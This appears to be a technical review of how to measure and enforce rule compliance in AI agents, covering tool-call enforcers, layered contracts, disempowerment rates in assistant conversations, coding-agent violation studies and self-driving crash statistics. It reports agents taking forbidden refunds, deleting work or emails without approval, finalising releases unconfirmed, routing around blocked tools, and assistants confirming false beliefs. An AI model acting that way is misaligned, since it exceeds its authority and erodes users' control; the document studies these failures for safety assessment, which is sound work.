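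*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two schemes for collecting evidence about self-driving cars in stages. One starts with a limited deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. The other reuses evidence from before a software change, provided there is reason to think the change was an improvement. A trial release of the personal agent to 50 people would produce 300 weeks of records in six weeks. The records would come from real use, but by only 50 users, who had agreed to try an unproven agent and would probably watch it more closely than later customers would.

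## Experiments with agents held to written rules at run time

Tests measure how often an agent breaks a rule. Designers can also put software between the agent and its tools to block forbidden actions, then compare the agent's behaviour with and without it. The mechanisms described here apply the written rules directly, whereas the monitor in *ProbGuard* intervenes when it predicts a high chance of a violation.

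### Checking each tool call before it runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a program called Agent-C that checks every tool call a language model proposes, such as a refund or a cancellation, before it takes effect. Developers write rules about the order and content of calls, such as one requiring the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it opens that customer's order. Agent-C translates the rules and the calls made so far into logic, adds the proposed call, and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy every rule. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the agent gets an error message instead.

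The experiments used 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 34 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. They ran each agent three times. "Conformed" in the table means the agent kept to the policy throughout a task, and the last column counts only tasks it completed while conforming.

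| Model and tasks | Safeguard | Conformed | Conformed and completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| | DynaGuard (a model that judges each call) | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| | AgentSpec (hand-written rules) | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | AgentSpec | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
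| | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | None | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 43.5% |

On the shop's forbidden requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a safeguard conformed in only 23.5% of tasks and took the harmful action in 29.4%. With Agent-C, it never took the harmful action. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may need less correction.

This is good evidence that enforcement caused the difference, because the same models attempted the same tasks with and without Agent-C, and the unrestricted agents also had the policy in their prompts. The gain in completed tasks is harder to interpret. An unrestricted agent that finishes a task but breaks a rule scores zero in the last column, so the agents with Agent-C may not have finished more tasks overall.

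### What the approval rule would look like

In these experiments, the agent records the user's approval by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. If the tool also recorded the recipient and amount, the approval clause of rule A1 could be written like this:

```
Before(pay(to = r1, amount = a1), True,
       action_confirmed(to = r2, amount = a2),
       r1 == r2 && a1 == a2)
```

The clause has a serious flaw that is easy to miss. It requires only that a matching approval exist somewhere earlier in the record. Once the user has approved £400 for a plumber, the agent may pay the plumber £400 every day, even after the user cancels the approval. Agent-C would enforce this faulty clause as strictly as a correct one. The designers could fix both faults by numbering each payment and checking that its approval is still in force.

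A language model can help write such rules. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy from English, a small model held to the translated rules conformed in every ordinary task and completed as many of them as it did under the hand-written rules. This result is more encouraging than the translation scores in the review by Dantas and colleagues, but it covers only one policy.

### Perfect conformance and a probability of 0.99

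"100% conformance" could refer to a theorem or to a count, and Kamath and colleagues give both.

According to the theorem, a run that has followed the rules so far will still follow them after any call that Agent-C allows, and every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules. The theorem assumes no distribution *D* and allows no ε, so it covers a fraudster's letter as well as an ordinary bill. It doesn't cover runs that end in an error with a duty outstanding, such as a notice the agent still had to send. It also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data between the check and the call, which would be false if the user cancelled on their phone just before the payment. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) has a similar theorem for agents that submit a proof with each call, which also depends on stated assumptions and on models of what the calls do.

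There were no violations in 199 tasks. If the tasks were independent draws from real use, this would support an upper limit of 1.5% on the violation rate per task at 95% confidence, which isn't enough to establish a 0.99 probability of compliance. Repeating the same tasks three times adds little evidence. The result mainly shows that the software works as designed.

A guarantee with a satisfaction probability of 0.99 permits some violations and applies only under a stated distribution *D*. But it can cover predicates that no program evaluates perfectly, such as whether a reasonable reader would take "yes, sort it out" as approval of a payment.

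Both claims are about conformance to the written rule. Suppose Agent-C controls the personal agent and every action needs a recorded approval, but for one in 1,000 actions the agent misreads a message and records an approval the user never gave. If these mistakes are independent, about 13% of weeks contain an action the user never approved, even though the log would still show 100% conformance.

A button that only the user can press would remove that error, but the user could still misunderstand what they are approving. They may approve a two-year contract believing that it runs for one year, perhaps because the agent's summary left out the length. Enforcement can ensure that the log contains an approval for exactly this contract, but it cannot ensure that the user understood it. Testers could investigate users' understanding only by studying people, for instance by inserting wrong requests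 in a trial and counting how many users approve them.

### SLEEC rules on a robot

Agent-C mostly blocks actions, whereas the system that De Sanctis and colleagues built can also assign tasks to a robot. Its monitor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". A rule engine works out which obligations follow, and another component turns those obligations into tasks that override the robot's current plans. The rules can change while the robot is running.

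They tested it with nine rules for the rehabilitation robot, which they had revised after interviewing four experts. The system produced the expected obligation in all 750 test cases, which used randomly chosen conditions. It took 76 milliseconds on average, including less than two for the rule engine. The test program ran on a small wheeled robot, but it supplied the conditions itself and logged the robot's responses rather than moving a real assistant around a ward. De Sanctis and colleagues also built a proof of concept on a real robot.

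The 750 cases show that the software applies the rules correctly once it has the right conditions, but not how often a robot would wrongly conclude that a patient is asleep or has consented. The test also included no comparison with a robot without the enforcer, so it can't show how much enforcement changes a robot's behaviour or whether patients are better off.

The experts disagreed about the purpose of the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, while another considered it simply a legal requirement. The robot behaves the same way in either case, so perfect enforcement can't show whether the rule protects agency.

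### Contracts that allow recovery

The contracts that Bhardwaj proposes let an agent break soft rules if it recovers in time. Bhardwaj argues for this with a simple calculation. If an agent complies with probability *q* at each step, independently, and recovers from a violation with probability *r*, then over *T* steps:

$$P(\text{no violation}) = q^T \qquad P(\text{no unrecovered violation}) \ \ge\ 1 - T(1-q)(1-r)$$

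With *q* at 0.99 and *T* at 100, the first probability is about 0.37. With *r* at 0.95, the second is at least 0.95. Bhardwaj describes this as turning a 36.6% compliance probability into a 95% guarantee, but the two figures describe different events, and the agent breaks its rules equally often in either case. Counting only unrecovered violations makes sense for a lapse in tone that the next message corrects. But the agent can't undo a letter it has already posted, so rule A1 has to be a hard rule.

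The experiments covered seven models and 1,980 sessions. In the main experiment, agents with a contract saw all the rules in their prompts, had a monitor, and got one chance to rewrite a response that broke a soft rule. When a response broke a hard rule, the monitor only logged it. Agents without a contract didn't see the rules. The comparison therefore combines the effect of knowing the rules with the effect of monitoring and correction. Bhardwaj also ran sessions with single components removed to separate these effects. GPT-4o-mini judged every response, although it was also one of the seven models tested.

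With contracts, the system detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that the baseline missed, but this doesn't show that the agents broke fewer rules. Compliance with hard rules was between 88% and 100%, but this score isn't a satisfaction probability. Bhardwaj defines it at each step as the share of hard rules that the agent satisfies. An agent with five hard rules and six turns per session could break one rule once in every session and still average 97%, although its probability of completing a session without a breach would be zero. With 30 sessions per condition, even a perfect record would leave violation rates of up to 9.5% possible.

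### Tasks that last a few minutes

Short tasks can't show how people respond to enforcement over time. With Agent-C and the larger Qwen model, an ordinary customer-service task took about eight minutes, and the simulated customer was given a goal and instructions for a single conversation. The personal agent's user might read the first 50 requests carefully and barely read the next 5,000. The rate of recorded approval would stay at 100%, even as an approval became weaker evidence that the user had considered the request.

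The agent's behaviour could also change. Rules on tool calls apply to named tools, so a limit on `pay` does not stop a booking tool from charging a stored card. An agent that has a memory and often has its calls blocked may find such a workaround without any bad intent, because it works. It has little opportunity to do so in an eight-minute task. The benchmark also keeps its policies and databases up to date, whereas a real user may change banks, lose a phone or give a sister permission to handle the rent.

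### Three layers of guarantees

Even perfect enforcement of one rule prevents only some of the possible failures. Bensalem and colleagues proposed in May 2026 to divide the work among three layers, each with a probabilistic assume-guarantee contract. Such a contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example that assumes a policy service supplies valid authorisation and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. In the three-layer design, each layer's guarantee satisfies the next layer's assumption.

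In the main example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone who is resting.

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that goes through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot may act in the situation it finds. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the robot skips that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so it has to drive slowly.
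- The functional layer controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm when it hands over a glass.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed, because each check depends on information that doesn't exist at the earlier stages. For example, no one can confirm in the morning that the corridor will be clear in the afternoon. They say that a single program making all three checks in turn would still have three layers, just not visibly separated. That makes the claim hard to refute, but also less informative. The design suits robots best, since an agent that writes letters has no arm to control and so has little use for the third layer.

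### Combining the three probabilities

Let *U*, *O* and *F* be the events that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. The chain rule of probability gives:

$$P(U \cap O \cap F) = P(U)\;P(O \mid U)\;P(F \mid U \cap O)$$

Suppose every factor is 0.99. Of 1,000 instructions, the user layer handles 990 correctly. The operational layer handles 99% of those correctly, or about 980, and the functional layer handles 99% of those, or about 970. The product is 0.9703. The calculation doesn't assume that the layers are independent, but the second and third factors are conditional, so someone has to measure the operational layer on the cases the user layer handled correctly.

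The other bound needs only each layer's own figure. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one layer fails is at most the sum of the three separate chances, so:

$$P(U \cap O \cap F)\ \ge\ P(U)+P(O)+P(F)-2$$

Three layers with guarantees of 0.99 each therefore give a guarantee of at least 0.97 for the whole system. Guaranteeing 0.99 for the whole system this way would require about 0.9967 from each layer. The three layers' figures must also use the same unit.

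Testing the layers separately takes more trials than testing the whole agent. To show 0.99 overall with 95% confidence, the testers could split both the permitted violations and the permitted error equally among the layers. Each layer would then need about 1,230 trials without a failure, compared with 299 for the whole agent. Separate testing is worthwhile if the designers can prove one layer correct, or replace one without testing the others again.

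For the care robot, Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative figures of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, which give an overall lower bound of only 0.77. If the operational layer's figure falls to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73.

Two of their other results are unreliable. They present one formula, which adds the chances of two layers failing together, as a lower bound, but it is an upper bound. In their own example it gives 0.830, which is above the exact value of 0.826. They also calculate 0.857 from the chain rule, which is exact too and should give the same answer. The two exact values differ because the assumed figures can't all be true at once. The simple bound of 0.77 isn't affected.

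### Layers that share a model

Several layers may rely on the same language model, so one odd phrasing could defeat them all. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem, but say it makes their bounds too cautious rather than wrong. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, warn that shared failures make a system look safer than it is. Both are right because they consider different designs.

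When all three layers must succeed, the system is more reliable if they fail on the same instructions. If each layer fails on the same 1% of instructions, all three succeed together 99% of the time, compared with about 97% if they fail independently. But shared failures make a second component less useful if it is there to catch the first one's mistakes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, to measure how often their failures coincided. A fixed program scored the results. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. If that figure applied to two detectors that each miss 1% of violations, both would miss about 0.95% of violations, roughly 95 times as many as if their misses were independent. Replacing the second agent with a different model significantly reduced the overlap.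 Since the experimenters chose which models to pair, this is evidence that sharing a model causes some of the joint failures. Among pairs of different models, whether both came from the same company made no significant difference.

Assuming the worst about how components' failures depend on each other gives a guarantee that is safe but often too weak to be useful. For four components, the guaranteed probability that all succeed is zero whenever their average reliability is below 75%. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by measuring how often combinations of components succeed together. In one four-stage system, going from ten such measurements to fourteen raised the guaranteed reliability from 0.25 to 0.41. They also prove that the usual shortcut of fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can get worse with more data, because its interval narrows around the wrong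 value.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest either using different language models in different layers or basing the functional layer on a separate physical model of the robot. The second option seems stronger, since different language models share much of their training data. The personal agent's equivalent would be a payment program that contains no language model.

### Remaining problems and alternatives

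The three-layer design is a proposal without experiments, and its probabilities are difficult to estimate. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so the steps can't be treated as independent trials. Conditions also drift after the tests. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts in which a small departure from the assumptions weakens the guarantee only slightly. Engineers can measure a departure in speed or temperature, but nobody has a suitable measure for language, where "pay it" and "don't pay it" differ by one short word. In systems of several agents, one agent can also mislead another without giving it any forbidden instruction. To address this, Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to an authorised person.

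Some researchers would rather train a model to be safe than surround it with contracts. Bensalem and colleagues see training as complementary, but doubt that it could provide the separate, checkable guarantees that certification needs. Running three checks in a row may be too slow for fast control, so they limit the proposal to agents that have time to deliberate. They have no theory of how much useful work the checks will prevent, but cite one system that blocked nearly all attacks without a large drop in the number of tasks it completed.

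The remaining objection is that a guarantee should be a proof, not a probability. Advocates of probabilistic guarantees agree wherever a proof is possible, but consider one unattainable for a whole system that includes a language model and an unpredictable world. Agent-C's theorem is consistent with this view because it covers only tool calls, not the user. Proofs and probabilistic guarantees also combine easily. If the designers prove one of the three layers correct, and the proof's assumptions hold, that layer's failure probability is zero. The other two layers then need a success probability of only 0.995 each for the whole system to reach 0.99.

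## Violation rates observed in real use

Most large records of real use so far concern chatbots, which advise people, and coding agents. The study most directly relevant to human agency is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers and two academic co-authors. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025.

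### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest, or write them a public comment that misstates their position.

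Empowerment in this sense differs from counting someone's options. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values is empowered, but would have very little power on Heitzig and Potham's measure. It also differs from rule A1, under which a user who reads an AI-written message and sends it has approved it, even if they don't believe part of it.

A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so a reader usually can't tell whether a decision fits those values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation creates. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. The potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor behaves well. They rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe:

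| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant supports questionable beliefs or leaves misperceptions unchallenged | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks the assistant what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

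The scale for actions largely measures how much a user delegates, so a rate of potential is not a violation rate. A personal agent that handles bills, bookings and letters could create severe potential just by doing its job, at least if the letters involve personal values.

### Two stages of classification

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each conversation's potential for the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might increase the risk, such as emotional attachment to the assistant or a personal crisis. If the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, it checked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. No person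 read the conversations, to protect privacy.

To check Opus, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and was within one level of 96%. The second figure is lenient, because it treats a moderate rating and a severe one as agreement. To check the first stage, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. Haiku discarded 11.7% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential for distortion.

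### The rates

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Severe potential | Distortion detected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.48% | 0.076% | 0.048% (0.045% to 0.052%) |
| Value judgments | 0.53% | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none |
| Actions | 0.88% | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%) |

The first column is calculated from the numbers of conversations that Sharma and colleagues sorted into groups, assuming they sorted every flagged conversation. Severe potential for reality distortion occurred in about one conversation in 1,300, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080%. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

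Opus counted a distortion of reality as actual if, for example, the user had ended a relationship because of a false belief the assistant had supported. For actions, the usual sign was that the user expressed regret. Some users, for instance, had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant wrote, and came back to say "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds. Each transcript covers one conversation, and someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. Others don't realise anything has gone wrong, and most users with a detected distortion of reality still held the false belief. Finding no distorted value judgments is especially weak evidence that none occurred, because the researchers never had a confirmed example to test their classifier on.

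The narrow intervals cover only sampling error, and the raters' errors could be much larger. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, that would produce about 1,100 false cases. The reported rate of 0.076% represents only about 1,140 cases. Fifty labelled conversations can't rule out such an error rate, because even if none of them contained a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%. Correcting for rater error would require far more labels. Some mistakes were visible in the results. For example, the category for users who treat the AI as their master also contained conversations in which users made the AI call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise estimates.

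Even so, a sample this large can reveal things that a small test would miss. For example, a test of 299 conversations would probably contain no case of severe reality distortion. Real users also do things a test designer might not think of. Some asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, and the assistant told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

### One assistant, several verdicts

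Suppose a regulator required each conversation to be free of disempowerment potential with probability at least 0.99. If only severe reality distortion counts as a violation, Claude's rate is 0.076%, well below the 1% allowed. If moderate potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment also counts, the rate is between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on how often the kinds occur together, so Claude may or may not meet the requirement.

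Whether Claude passes also depends on the subject of the conversation. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was below 1% in software development, about 5% in healthcare and wellness, and about 8% in relationships and lifestyle. Claude would pass for programming but fail by a wide margin for relationship advice. Software made up about 40% of all use, so the company could lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, without changing the assistant.

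None of these answers is wrong, so the severity cut-off and the population need to be chosen before anyone sees the data. For a requirement about agency, a separate limit for personal conversations seems better than one averaged over all conversations, because personal conversations are where people make decisions about their own lives.

### A rise with several explanations

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

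People had begun to use Claude more for personal matters, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models improved, fewer users would have had reason to complain about failed tasks, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over several months.

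The records can't separate these causes. An experiment could partly separate them by giving the older and newer models the same messages and comparing their replies.

### What users' approval shows

For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Ratings were also above average when users had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that they had acted against their values.

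The comparison is limited because a rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some people may also have good reasons for wanting to be told what to do. But the result is a problem for using approval as the test of agency. People approve before they know the consequences, and someone with a false belief may keep approving afterwards.

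Training on approval may not correct the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Preference models score an assistant's replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, and used the preference model to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each prompt. The share of disempowering replies stayed about the same.

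### Agents that act

Coding agents provide the best public records of agents at work, because some developers publish their sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, for instance by marking a task as done without getting the approval the developer had asked for. That is about 30 such episodes per 100 sessions.

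Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most, the agent exceeded its authority, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation or deleting uncommitted work. A requirement that a session cause no such damage would pass at 0.99, but a requirement that the agent break no explicit instruction would almost certainly fail. The count of 11 is uncertain because a model graded severity, and its grades matched those of experts on only 64% of a sample of episodes.

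Broken instructions also grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall number of episodes per message fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience to a developer's limits, since it is easier to check whether code works.

Tang and colleagues count a violation only if the developer objects. In *SWE-chat* (2026), one of the two collections of sessions they used, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts. But developers can't object to violations they don't notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error. The true number of violations is therefore probably higher than the number of objections.

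Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a wider range of agents. Claude examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It estimated that 73% had some human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The irreversible share would be far higher for an agent that mainly sends letters. Anthropic could see only single actions, not whole sessions, so these records don't give the chance of a violation over a week.

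The same study followed users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and intervening when necessary. This approach may work well for code, which a developer can usually restore, but it would not satisfy rule A1.

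Developers also hold records that outsiders can't examine. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI monitored private internal traffic and discovered cases of agents exceeding their instructions. An independent assessor of the personal agent would need access to such logs, and the agent's users would have to consent to someone reading their letters.

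### Self-driving cars

Crashes are much easier to count than distorted beliefs. They happen at a definite time and leave physical evidence, and US regulations require operators of self-driving cars to report any crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. Dividing the count by miles driven is an obvious way to calculate a rate.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

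Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
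| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The record is now almost as long as the one Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it doesn't directly answer their question because these figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

Earlier data from the same record show how a larger sample narrows the estimate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023. That was only about three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2. With about 180 injury crashes by mid-2026, the range is roughly 0.58 to 0.78.

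Even for cars, the crash rate depends on which crashes are counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, examined 736 reported crashes in which automation was in use. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would have made the automated cars look far worse than they were. When IIHS counted only crashes this serious, it found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

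That comparison is possible only because the police have recorded human crashes for decades. Sharma and colleagues had no such benchmark for human advisers, so their study can't show whether someone with a relationship problem is more likely to end up with distorted beliefs after asking Claude or a friend.

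## What a 0.99 bound covers over a long deployment

Crash records and chat records give a rate per unit of use, such as a mile or a conversation. A person may keep a personal agent for years, and a company may supply it to thousands of people, so a buyer also needs to know what a bound on one unit implies for many units. That depends on which unit the 0.99 applies to and whether one violation makes others more likely.

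### From one action to a year

If we assume for now that each of the agent's 20 daily actions independently complies with rule A1 with probability 0.99, the chance of a day without a violation is 0.82, as it was for the late notices, and the chance of a week without one is 0.24. The chance of a year without one, over 7,300 actions, is about 1 in 10³².

The other readings of "0.99" are stricter. The last column shows how many independent actions testers would need to observe, with no violations, to support each reading with 95% confidence.

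| 0.99 applies to | Permitted risk per action | Chance of a clean year | Violations expected per year | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 1% | practically 0% | 73 | 299 |
| Each day | 0.05% | 2.6% | 3.7 | about 6,000 |
| Each week | 0.007% | 59% | 0.5 | about 42,000 |
| Each year | 0.00014% | 99% | 0.01 | about 2.2 million |

For a 0.99 chance of a year without violations, each action's probability of a violation can be at most about 1.4 in a million. One user's agent would take 298 years to carry out the 2.2 million violation-free actions needed to show this. A simulator that runs a week in ten minutes would take 108 days, or about a day on a hundred machines. That is feasible, but someone still has to check all those actions for violations, and a rater with even a tiny false-positive rate would report some that never happened.

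A one-year period is also arbitrary. A 0.99 chance of no violation in each year gives a 0.90 chance of no violation over ten years.

### From one user to a fleet

Suppose the company has 100,000 users and each has a 0.99 chance of a year without a violation. Each year, about 1,000 of them will have a violation, or nearly three a day. If the users' risks are independent, even 69 users are enough for an even chance of at least one violation in a year.

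A company that wanted a 0.99 chance of no violations across its fleet of 100,000 for a year would need the probability of a violation to be at most 1.4 in 100 billion per action. Showing this by testing would take about 218 billion actions without a violation, which is 298 years of activity for the fleet. Only a proof could support such a figure, and proofs are possible only for narrow parts of the agent, such as the payment program.

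A large fleet also receives more strange inputs. Jones and colleagues point out that a deployment with a million queries has to allow for the one-in-a-million query. If one letter in 10,000 is worded so that the agent will probably misread it, then in a year someone who gets 500 letters has about a 5% chance of receiving one, and the fleet gets about 5,000. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of each query in one part of a collection and used the results to predict how risky the worst query in the rest would be. The predictions were reliable, but both parts came from the same collection, so the method may do worse on letters of a new kind.

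### When violations are not independent

All these figures change if violations tend to occur together. Suppose the agent misreads the dialect of 1% of its users and so violates the rule in every action it takes for them, but never violates it for anyone else. A randomly chosen action still complies with probability 0.99, but 99% of users now go the whole year without a violation, whereas almost none would if violations were independent.

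The fleet has 7.3 million violations a year in both cases. If violations are independent, chance variation averages out over each user's 7,300 actions, so nearly everyone has between 50 and 100 violations. In the dialect case, the cause is a feature of the user and is present in every action, so 1,000 people have 7,300 violations each.

Violations can also be concentrated in time. If each of 100,000 users has a 0.99 chance of a year without a violation, that could mean violations affect about 1,000 users every year, or that a faulty update affects all 100,000 in one year out of a hundred.

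Without any assumption about how violations are related, the chance of a clean run lies between two bounds:

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{no violation in } n \text{ actions})\ \le\ 1-\max_i\, p_i$$

Here *p_i* is the probability that action *i* violates the rule. The lower bound is Boole's inequality again, and it is exact when no two violations can happen together. The upper bound holds because a run can be clean only if its riskiest action is clean. It is exact when violations all happen together, as they do for the users with the misread dialect. With a 1% risk per action, the chance of a clean day is between 0.80 and 0.99. From the hundredth action onwards, the lower bound is zero and, as *AI Harness* (2026) notes for sums of this kind, the calculation provides no guarantee.

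As with the late notices, dropping the independence assumption makes almost no difference to a designer when the risks are small. It matters much more to testers, because the actions they count as separate evidence may not be independent. If the agent either always or never fails a given user, one clean action for each of 299 users is enough to show that 99% of users will have a clean year. If violations are independent, it takes 2.2 million clean actions. Nobody knows beforehand which case applies, so the safe design is to simulate 299 separate users for a full year each. This also takes about 2.2 million actions, but it is valid however the violations within a year are related.

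After deployment, the developers can check whether violations are concentrated among some users by comparing the share of users who had none with the share expected if runs were independent. According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), hidden differences between runs make it more likely that all of them succeed than if they were independent. If the violation rate is 1% per action and 90% of users still have a week without violations, when independence predicts 24%, a minority of users must be experiencing most of the violations.

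### What a clean record predicts

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a result about long runs that doesn't assume that actions are independent. If the next action has at least a probability ε > 0 of a violation after every possible history without violations, the chance of at least one violation in *n* actions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n, and a violation is certain eventually. A violation is still certain eventually if the minimum risk varies, as long as its sum over all future actions is infinite.

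The example of the misread dialect doesn't meet the condition, so the result doesn't apply to it. After one clean action, a user is known to be among the 99% who face no remaining risk. An agent may also never commit a violation if its risk falls fast enough. If the risk of the *k*th action is 1% divided by *k*², the chance of never having a violation is 0.984. If it is 1% divided by *k*, the chance of a clean year is 0.91, but a violation is still certain eventually.

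It is hard to tell from test results whether an agent's risk falls over time. Researchers have had the same problem measuring success at long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. In later data, the failure rate appeared to fall as a task went on, and Ord changed his mind.

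Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such data can't settle the question, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. For the personal agent, suppose half the users have a 10% risk every week and the other half 0.1%. The average risk in the first week is about 5%. Among users who have had 26 clean weeks, it is 0.7%, because few of the high-risk users are left. The agent appears seven times safer even though no user's risk has changed.

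Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish between the two explanations. Zhao cites an analysis of tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If the runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. The analysis covers failures to complete tasks rather than rule violations, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent's runs are independent.

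Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as easy as the same steps on their own. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Most of this effect may come from the longer prompts. Even so, a week-long test without violations may be weak evidence about the first week of a year-long assignment.

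### How earlier events change the risk

Shen and colleagues ran experiments on a rule very like A1. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to carry on, and it deletes emails without asking.

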